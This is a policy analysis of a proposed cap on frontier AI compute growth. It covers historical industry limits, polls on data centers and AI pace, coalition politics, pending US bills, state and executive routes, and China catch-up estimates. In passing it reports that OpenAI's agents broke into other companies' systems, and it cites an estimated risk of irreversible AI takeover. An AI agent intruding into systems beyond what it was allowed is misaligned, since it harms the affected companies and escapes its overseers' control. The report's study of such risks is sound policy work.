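Critics of licensing often point to New York's taxis. The city issued its first taxi licenses, called medallions, for $10 each in 1937, after years of too many drivers competing for too few passengers. Owners then successfully campaigned against issuing more, and the city added none until the 1990s, according to Gotham Gazette. By 2014 a medallion cost over $1 million, an average rise of 16% a year. But the limit didn't protect owners from Uber and Lyft, and after those companies arrived the price fell to around $600,000 by 2016 and much lower by 2019, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2025). Rosenthal, in a *New York Times* investigation, blames much of the crash on industry leaders who had inflated prices and steered drivers into reckless loans. Schaller Consulting's *Villain or Bogeyman?*,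 written before the crash, argued that critics blamed the medallion system for too much. The main warning for a compute cap is that anyone who has paid a high price for a tradable allowance will fight any loosening of the cap, even if the danger it was meant to address has passed.

### When large firms backed a limit

Three of the limits appealed to large firms that were already doing badly in some way. Oil was selling for less than it cost to produce, DuPont had spare capacity and flat prices, and cigarette makers were spending more to sell to fewer smokers. A limit on everyone's output or advertising offered them relief. Suppliers with weak business have reason to oppose such limits, because a shipyard short of work, for example, needs its customers to order more. AI developers are short of chips and their sales are growing, so they need relief much less. But as with the cigarette makers,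 part of their spending only offsets their rivals' spending.

Large firms also like quotas based on past shares, but they have accepted less favorable ones. In 1931, four of the 24 largest oil companies in East Texas told the legislature that they would support any prorationing bill, however it divided the quotas. They were desperate enough to accept rules that favored small competitors. A leading AI developer that, unlike these companies, supported only a cap based on each firm's past compute would seem to care more about its market share than about the limit.

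DuPont is the only one of these companies that had a better product ready to sell. It needed a limit on CFCs because nobody would buy the expensive substitute otherwise. AI developers have no equivalent product. Under a cap on training, they could sell more inference from existing models, but they can do that without a cap, and customers would generally prefer the better models that the cap delayed. The closest case would be a developer that could build equally good models with far less compute. It would lose little from a tight cap, while its rivals would struggle.

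A limit does little to help the firms that obey it if others can ignore it. Texas needed federal help to enforce its limits on oil output, and taxi medallion owners lost their protection when companies that weren't legally taxis entered the market. The United States can restrict chip exports, but smuggling and remote access already weaken those controls. Leading AI developers should therefore be more willing to support a cap if China is also under one or has too few chips to catch up.

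In two of the cases, the firms also faced the threat of something worse. DuPont expected strict American rules, and the Federal Communications Commission was already moving to take cigarette advertising off the air. AI developers face no comparable threat from Congress. If one appeared, such as a bill to halt large training runs, some of them might come to see a growth cap as safer.

### How far the comparisons hold

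The table gives the closest likeness between each case and frontier AI, and the most important difference.

| Case | Position of the largest firms | Likeness to frontier AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil | for the limit | firms race, and newcomers undermine agreements | oil sold below cost, while AI computing is scarce |
| Cigarette advertising | for the limit | much spending only offsets rivals' spending | training improves the product and attracts new customers |
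| DuPont and CFCs | against, then for | the leader has the strongest research | DuPont had a costlier substitute that only a ban could sell |
| European power | had it imposed on them | free allowances would be valuable | AI customers can switch to suppliers outside the cap |
| Shipbuilders | against, as suppliers | chipmakers also supply a race | chips have many other buyers, cruisers had almost none |
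| New York taxis | for keeping licenses scarce | owners of scarce permits resist new ones | AI methods change much faster than taxis did |

The biggest difference between CFCs and frontier compute is the growth rate. Demand for CFCs was rising by several percent a year when DuPont changed sides. At 3% a year, a freeze would have left third-year sales about 8% lower than they would have been without it, and producers could have made up the lost revenue by raising prices 9%. The own-base cap in the earlier example cuts the leading developer's third-year training compute by 94%. To make up for that through prices alone, the developer would have to earn about 16 times as much from each unit of compute.

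That figure overstates the lost revenue, because a cap on training would still let developers serve more customers. But no industry in the table voluntarily gave up nearly that much growth, so DuPont's reversal is weak evidence that AI leaders would welcome a cap now.

If AI demand fell short and left developers with idle data centers, they would be much more like the oil companies of 1931, and a rule that stopped everyone from expanding could help their prices recover. Legislators should be more suspicious of a cap that leading developers request during such a glut than of one they support during a shortage.

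### Which cases are missing

These cases don't show how often large firms support limits. Historians and economists mostly study limits that became law, because those produce quotas, prices and court records. An industry that quietly persuades legislators to drop a proposal may leave almost no record. Shearer's work for the shipbuilders became a national scandal only because he sued them for his pay. There are probably more cases like his than the literature suggests, so this list probably understates opposition to limits.

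The studies have biases. Doron wrote about cigarettes for a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, which tends to be skeptical of regulation, and the case appealed to him as a clear example of an industry using regulation for its own ends. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on DuPont officials, who had reason to present the company's decision as farsighted. The conditions for support also come from the same few cases that seem to confirm them. A fairer test would start with every serious proposal to limit output in a given period, including those that failed, and only then check what the largest firms did.

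## Groups outside the industry that could support a limit

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, which voters in 10 states decided on November 3, 2026. They sided against data centers in 40. Polls find that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. These results don't show that most Americans support a cap on compute growth, because nobody asked the voters or poll respondents about training compute, and most of what they want would not limit it.

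### What voters and states have decided

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Nine of these 40 votes were advisory and have no legal force. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

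Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A one-gigawatt AI campus uses 40 times that much, so these bans would stop a frontier developer but allow a small facility.

The 41 contests are not a fair sample of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But exit polls suggest opposition is widespread. Large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that most voters called them a top issue. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to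 AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Democrats did well almost everywhere that day, so it is hard to tell how much the issue helped them.

State governments have been more hesitant. At least 11 states were considering a pause on data center construction in the spring, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one that would have lasted until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, even though she conceded that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given what had happened in other states, MultiState reported. New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year ban on large data centers.

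### What a local ban leaves alone

Opponents of data centers mostly object to their local effects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) reports that conservative farmers and ranchers have joined left-leaning environmental groups because both worry about water, pollution and shrinking farmland. A law could address all these complaints without slowing AI.

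The developer in the earlier example has 100 units of compute, plans to have 300 next year and uses half for training and research. It wants to put 50 of the new units in a data center campus in an Ohio county. Suppose Congress passes a bill that lets any county ban large data centers, makes data centers pay for the power lines and plants they need, restricts their use of scarce water, and requires safety tests before a developer releases a model. The county bans the campus, so the developer builds it in another state, pays more for power and tests its models. It still uses 150 units for training and research, three times as many as this year, whereas a growth cap of 1.6 would have limited it to 80.

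The cost rule would hardly discourage the developer either. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion to build and uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year if it runs continuously. If the rule raised the developer's electricity price by 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the developer would pay about $175 million more a year.

A growth cap could disappoint the county just as much. If the cap covered only training and research, the developer could still build the campus and fill it with chips that run AI models for customers, and the neighbors would have the same noise and power lines.

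If enough places banned new data centers, the bans could work like a cap on chips. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) argues that the effect on AI capacity could be substantial. But companies could still put better chips in their existing data centers, so a ban would favor developers and cloud providers with many sites, much as an own-base cap favors developers with a lot of existing compute. Companies could also build abroad, where American inspectors would find it harder to count their chips.

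### What the polls asked

A steady majority of adults thinks AI is advancing too quickly. In February, 63% said so, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An AP-NORC Center poll in late September found 64%, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems and Amodei called for a slowdown. The polls offered slightly different answer choices, but their similar results suggest that these events changed few minds about the pace of AI.

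Americans want to "slow development but not stop it", according to the title of a September report on CBS News' poll *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found 67% in favor of a pause, but its question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no downside. When Fox News gave voters a choice between a careful approach and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten still preferred the careful approach, Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

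Public support for a limit can depend heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's drew 63% support against no regulation, but only 21% against mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers with no AI rules to data centers with guardrails, which included help for workers such as retraining. The institute recruited people through online opt-in panels, which are less reliable than random samples, but that could hardly explain the 42-point difference in support for the temporary ban. Opponents of a growth cap could probably win over many of its supporters by offering a testing law instead.

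Opinion about data centers can also change separately from opinion about AI. Opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. People who used AI heavily were about as opposed to a local data center as people who never used it. An earlier Gallup poll found 71% opposed, according to Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). Much of the difference may be because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers, and a quarter did.

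| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July 30–August 4, 2025; 1,509 adults | Support or oppose pausing work on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger rules exist | 67% favor, 16% oppose |
| Balara (Fox News) | published December 18, 2025; registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful |
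| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026; adults | AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace" | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| Jones (Gallup) | March 2–18, 2026; adults | Favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 71% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% standards, 21% ban |
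| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026; 1,320 adult citizens | Oppose or support new data centers in their area | 61% oppose, 14% support |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | AI is developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right" | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

None of these questions mentions a limit on compute, but the polls suggest that supporters of a cap would start with some advantages. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so voters might also doubt that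 Congress could design a good cap.

### Why a majority can lose

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a large group can fail to get something its members want. People gain from a law that benefits everybody whether or not they helped to pass it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A company that would lose billions of dollars under the law has enough at stake to fight it alone.

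Suppose a growth cap would be worth $100 billion to America's roughly 260 million adults, or about $385 each, and would cost one chipmaker $20 billion. Suppose also that a $50 million campaign, for or against, would change the chance that the cap passes by one percentage point. A campaign against the cap would save the chipmaker $200 million on average, four times what it spends. A campaign for the cap would be worth $1 billion to the public but only $3.85 to each person, so nobody would pay for it alone. As a result, only the chipmaker campaigns, even though the public has five times as much at stake.

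Olson's theory also helps explain why local bans have done much better than limits on AI itself. The people near a proposed site are few, they know each other, and each expects to be harmed directly. When a ban is on the ballot, their neighbors only have to vote for it. The United States has no national ballot measures, so supporters of a federal cap would have to persuade Congress, where organized money has more influence.

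According to Olson, large groups mostly organize by offering members something that outsiders don't get, or by making people join. Once an organization exists, it can lobby as a sideline. A union that bargains over wages already has staff and dues, and a church already has a congregation. If either decided to support a cap, it wouldn't have to build a movement first. The same is true of consumer groups. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes that Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition was calling for a moratorium on very large data centers in 2024.

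### What could make up for it

Rich donors can partly solve the problem. In Olson's terms, a group is "privileged" if at least one member cares enough to pay for everyone. AI safety has had such donors. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause. The institute has since paid for research on public opinion, including its own *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. But donors choose their own priorities. Anthropic, for example, gave to Public First Action, which doesn't ask for a growth cap.

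Alarming incidents can also build support for a limit, because people can understand a break-in without following AI policy. Axios attributes the momentum for a slowdown partly to the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents and partly to Anthropic's disclosure in April that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Polls on AI's pace moved little, so these incidents seem to have affected people in the industry and in Washington more than the public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, did report that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but 86% supported independent safety standards, which a law could require without limiting compute.

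Employees at the AI companies are the most unusual supporters. Their small number makes them easier to organize, and legislators can't easily dismiss them as ignorant. More than 1,200 had signed the letter on pacing by the time Axios wrote about it. Leo Gao, a signer at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Employees' knowledge would help in drafting a cap, because they know which kinds of research an easily evaded rule would miss, but it would be much less useful on local questions such as a county's water supply.

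### What each group wants

A cap could help or hurt workers who fear for their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. A cap on training might delay the models that could replace him. But it would also free chips for inference, which could make existing models cheaper and lead employers to adopt them sooner. If today's models can already do a worker's job, that worker might be worse off for the first few years.

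Unions outside construction have tended to ask for limits on how employers use AI. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that restricts studios' use of AI in writing scripts. The Teamsters have campaigned for laws that require a human driver in autonomous trucks. Rules like these protect members directly, and a union can enforce a contract itself. A cap on compute growth would be a less certain protection for members, and non-members would benefit from it just as much.

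Some religious leaders and populists have gone further than the unions. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Signers included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI; Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist; and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. The signatures show that people with very different politics can support the same demand when it is short and simple. They don't show support for a cap on compute growth, because the ban would allow any amount of compute for less capable systems.

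Populists on the left often see the issue as a fight against wealthy companies. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes the November votes as a revolt against "tech oligarchs". In Michigan, the climate organizer William Lawrence won a Democratic House primary after supporting a data center moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. In Texas, the Republican governor Greg Abbott promised to end the state's data center tax break, which costs more than $1 billion a year. Ending a tax break pleases people on both sides, but it doesn't limit what anyone trains.

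The AI Now Institute calls the argument over AI "a fight about power, not progress". It wants campaigns about electricity bills, wages and prices, and says warnings about human extinction are often "disconnected from people's material realities". Critics like AI Now could support a cap that took away the leaders' advantage. They would have good reason to oppose an own-base cap, and some would distrust even a common ceiling if Anthropic had asked for it.

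| Group | Main demand | What a growth cap on training would do for it | Where it might leave the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents near sites | No large data center nearby | Little, unless developers build less | If the law overrides local bans |
| Electricity customers | Lower bills | Little | Once data centers pay their own costs |
| Workers and unions outside construction | Protection from replacement | Delays better models, may make today's cheaper | If employers accept limits on AI use |
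| AI safety organizations | Less risk of catastrophe | Slows the most capable models | If a capability threshold looks safer |
| Religious groups | Human dignity and control | Slows AI but doesn't govern its use | If the bill ignores work and children |
| Populists of left and right | Less power for technology companies | Depends on the design | Over climate rules and China |
| Critics of concentration | More competition, public control | Helps only if rivals can catch up | If the leaders help to write it |
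| Frontier-company employees | A slowdown that covers every company | Close to what they asked for | If it covers only their employer |

### Where the coalition could split

Safety advocates may disagree about local bans on data centers. Some may welcome anything that makes compute scarcer. Others would rather keep large data centers in the United States, where the government can inspect them much more easily than overseas. They may also see no reason to stop a data center that only runs existing models for hospitals or schools. A federal bill that limited training but overrode local bans might suit this second group, but it would turn residents who support the bans from allies into opponents.

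Nuclear power could also divide these groups. Someone who fears advanced AI may still want new reactors for the sake of the climate and be glad to have technology companies pay for them. According to Levy, the Trump administration wants to turn Cold War uranium plants into sites that combine data centers and power stations. A safety advocate could accept such a site under a strict training cap, while an environmental group might fight both the reactor and the data center. Republicans and Democrats in the AP-NORC poll also disagreed more about environmental harm and foreign competition than about keeping AI under human control, so a bill that also covered energy policy might lose votes.

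A cap's supporters face a harder choice over Anthropic's support. Its money and expertise could help them, but each sign of its influence would make competition advocates more suspicious. The supporters might keep both Anthropic and the competition advocates by choosing terms that a company trying to keep rivals out would dislike, such as a common ceiling with public inspectors and no free allowances. Anthropic might then withdraw its support, but many competition advocates would see that as a reason to back the cap.

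Opponents of a cap could divide the coalition more easily by meeting some of its demands. Large cloud and AI companies have already pledged to pay for the power capacity that utilities build for them. If they also accepted safety tests and stayed out of counties that opposed them, many of the cap's potential supporters would have what they wanted, and the companies could still train models of any size.

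## Routes by which a binding limit could become law

Congress could pass a cap, the president could try to order one, states could impose their own, or the United States and China could agree on one. Donald Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, could veto a bill from Congress and challenge state laws in court, and an order or an agreement with China would need his signature. Supporters of a cap therefore need either his consent or enough Republican votes in Congress to override his veto.

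### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. When the new Congress meets in January, they will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two allied independents, and at least 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races undecided. Any bill that doesn't pass before then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Most bills need only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but 60 senators must first agree to end debate. This lets 41 senators block almost anything, a tactic known as the filibuster. If the whole Democratic caucus supported a cap, it would still need four Republicans. The rule can stop even popular bills, such as September's bill on data center power costs.

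A majority of senators could abolish the rule. Mesa reports in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that Chris Van Hollen, who wants to end it, lost his challenge for the Democratic leadership on December 1. The winner, Chuck Schumer, hasn't said what he would do.

A budget bill needs only 51 Senate votes, but its provisions must concern taxes and spending, which would probably exclude a direct limit on training. A tax on training compute might qualify, such as the one felipecalerof proposes, whose rate rises with a company's compute. However, a developer racing for hundreds of billions of dollars might pay the tax and keep training, and Trump could veto a budget bill like any other.

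Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, quotes Philip Wallach, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, as saying that Trump is at about the weakest point of either of his terms. Wallach thought such bipartisan coalitions no longer looked inconceivable.

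Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, after he vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020. Supporters of a compute cap could attach it to a defense or spending bill, hoping Republicans would vote for the whole package. But in 2020 Republicans were voting for a bill they already wanted. If enough of them disliked the cap, party leaders would probably remove it to save the rest of the bill.

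Those leaders also decide which bills get a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats will set the schedule from January, which removes that obstacle for bills their leaders like.

Supporters could also wait for a new president, who would take office in January 2029. If frontier training compute keeps growing at its present rate, it will be nearly 30 times larger by then, and developers will probably have signed many more contracts that a cap could make unprofitable.

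### What the pending bills would limit

Members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only one, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast developers grow.

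Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline in November and have since released a discussion draft. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. Compute is an input, so CAISI could apparently cap its growth without another act of Congress. It might instead limit how companies divide their compute. AI Futures Project, for example, suggests that they use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers.

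The draft, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, would have companies "specify" the bounds and then keep to them. If CAISI accepted whatever a company proposed, a leading company could choose a limit just above its planned growth. CAISI could instead impose either a cap measured from each company's own base or a common ceiling for all companies. Congress could settle how the limits are set in the bill, or leave companies to lobby CAISI about it later.

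Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed. At its present rate, frontier training compute would grow about 11-fold in that time, so a cap would start from a much higher base. If Trump signed the act in July 2027, its main powers would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office. That might make it easier for him to sign, but Republicans would be giving a strong power to the next president without knowing who that would be.

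The act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government could use it to halt one model without slowing anyone's compute growth.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They could still train models of any size, though the risk of refusal might discourage the most expensive runs. Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and wanted a law requiring every company to have them.

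The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the July version with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has not formally joined the new one. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It required an annual independent audit of those developers that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. These thresholds determined which developers had duties under the bill but did not limit anyone's training.

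Other proposals go further or do much less. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a national moratorium on data centers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the office of Rep. Whitesides presents as a direct response to the employees' letter on pacing, would restrict nobody. It would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors, which could help CAISI decide when a limit was needed.

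| Proposal | Effect on compute | Effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | CAISI could limit its growth | CAISI could limit their growth |
| MONITOR Act | none directly | approval needed before release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | none directly | government may block dangerous models |
| Sanders superintelligence ban | none directly | permanent ban above a certain level |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | halts new data centers | slows them if compute runs short |
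| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | none | government tracks self-improvement |

### What the president could do without Congress

Existing law gives the president clearer authority to demand information from developers than to limit their growth. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, that made companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. A president who tried to forbid such runs would probably face a lawsuit, and the companies would have a strong precedent in the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

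AI Futures Project thinks the government could require developers to slow down today with almost no preparation, because a rule that they use all their compute to serve customers would be fairly simple to check. But even if such a rule is practical, that doesn't mean a president could issue it alone. A president has more freedom over federal purchases, and could refuse to buy AI from companies that exceeded a growth limit. Developers would then weigh the lost contracts against the value of growing faster.

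So far the Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force.

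Neither deadline limits compute. The auditors could still help enforce a later cap, because someone would have to check how much compute each company used for research. Informal pressure may also go further than the written commitments. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval system would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If officials can hold up a release without a specific law, they could presumably also discourage a training run.

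A limit set by executive order would need Trump's support, and his recent statements on regulation are mixed. In early November he said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Even if he issued an order, his successor could revoke it, so developers with contracts into the 2040s might treat the limit as a temporary delay.

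### What states can do alone

States have the most control over AI's physical infrastructure. They and their local governments decide where companies may build data centers, and state commissions set the terms on which utilities serve them. As with local bans, these powers would limit chips nationally only if many states used them at once.

A state that wanted to limit training would have to reach companies that train their models elsewhere, which it could try to do by restricting sales within its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even on farms in other states. California might similarly ban the sale of models from developers that exceeded a growth limit, though a court could decide that a limit on AI burdens interstate trade too much.

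One large state could in effect impose a mild limit on the whole country, because developers would obey it to keep their customers there. A strict limit would need several states to adopt it. If a developer earned a tenth of its profits in California, for example, it would accept a limit that cut its total profits by a twentieth, but it would give up its Californian customers to avoid one that cut them by a fifth. Governors can also veto AI bills, as Gavin Newsom did with SB 1047.

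The federal government could override state limits. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025 and told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but lawsuits could delay one for years. Rep. Don Beyer's office announced a bill to repeal the order (*Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*), but Trump would presumably veto it.

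Congress could preempt state laws directly, but support has weakened. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year version in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Democrats who lead the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to support it the same day. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to three functions, and none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws.

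Preemption of state AI laws might still be part of a bargain. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators worked in September on a draft that would require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the talks were already in difficulty over how far the bill should go. A future bill could offer developers one national rule for training in return for a cap on compute growth, and leave decisions about sites to local governments. It would probably gain support from some Republicans but lose some of the safety groups that want states to remain free to go further.

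### Would a cap hand China the lead?

The main argument in Washington against a cap is that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. A growth cap would only slow American developers, so their lead should last longer than it would under a halt.

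Let L be the American lead in months of progress at today's American pace. Let c be China's pace and p the American pace under a cap, both as shares of today's American pace. China catches up after

L/(c − p) months,

if c is larger than p. Under a complete halt, p is 0. Closing a six-month lead in twelve months then means that c is 0.5, or half today's American pace. A four-month lead gives a c of one-third and an eight-month lead gives two-thirds.

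To estimate p for a cap of 1.6, combine compute with better methods. Without a cap, training compute grows fivefold a year, and better methods make it about 2.8 times as effective. If the cap doesn't affect methods, American progress continues at

ln(1.6 × 2.8)/ln(5 × 2.8) ≈ 0.57

of its present pace. If the cap also halves the speed at which methods improve, p falls to about 0.37.

| American lead today | China's pace, c | Catch-up if the US halts | Catch-up under a cap of 1.6 | Catch-up if the cap also slows methods |
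|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.33 | 1 year | never | never |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 1 year | never | about 4 years |
| 8 months | 0.67 | 1 year | nearly 7 years | just over 2 years |

The longest lead disappears fastest because every row uses the same estimate of a year, so a longer lead implies faster Chinese progress. The result depends heavily on that estimate, which comes from an organization that favors pacing. The result also assumes that China's pace stays constant. If Chinese developers obtained many more chips, they could catch up much sooner. Still, the objection is far stronger against a halt than against a moderate growth cap.

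A cap would also leave Chinese developers with weaker American models to copy and, as AI Futures Project adds, worse algorithms to steal. This is one reason to expect them to slow down when American developers do. The effect would last only as long as they depend on American progress, and a strong Chinese model such as Kimi K3 suggests that copying may not account for all of their own progress.

### What an agreement with China would need

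If China accepted a limit too, most of the objection would disappear. But as of early December 2026, the US and China have no agreement limiting AI compute. In their best-known agreement on AI, from November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement did not require either side to give up chips or admit inspectors.

A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, so Democrats would again need 11 Republicans if everyone voted. Trump could sign a less formal agreement without the Senate, but he would probably need Congress to make American developers obey it. A future president could also abandon it more easily than a treaty.

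The United States and China would want different caps because the United States is ahead. A cap based on each country's existing compute would keep China in second place, while a common ceiling would let it catch up. China might accept a stricter limit in return for more American chips, but many in Congress would refuse to allow the sales. Each government would also need to find hidden data centers and count the compute that developers rent abroad. On the day Sanders unveiled his ban, technology executives urged the United Nations to act, but the United States and China can each veto binding Security Council resolutions.

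AI Futures Project would start with domestic limits, then tighten them if China adopted similar rules and relax them if it accelerated. In its illustration of what the United States could achieve alone, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if AI advances at full speed, and careful regulation that keeps the country ahead of China reduces it to about 40%. The figures are only examples, but a remaining risk of that size would be a good reason to want China's cooperation even after Congress had acted.

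### Leading developers with safety groups

This coalition would probably include Anthropic, perhaps OpenAI, and the groups that wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups listed their minimum terms as binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The terms did not include a compute cap. Signers included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, whose conservative members might help reach Republicans.

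A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) used the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but required the risk to be "foreseeable and material". It is harder to prove that harm is imminent than that a risk meets this standard, especially before anyone has used the model.

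Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

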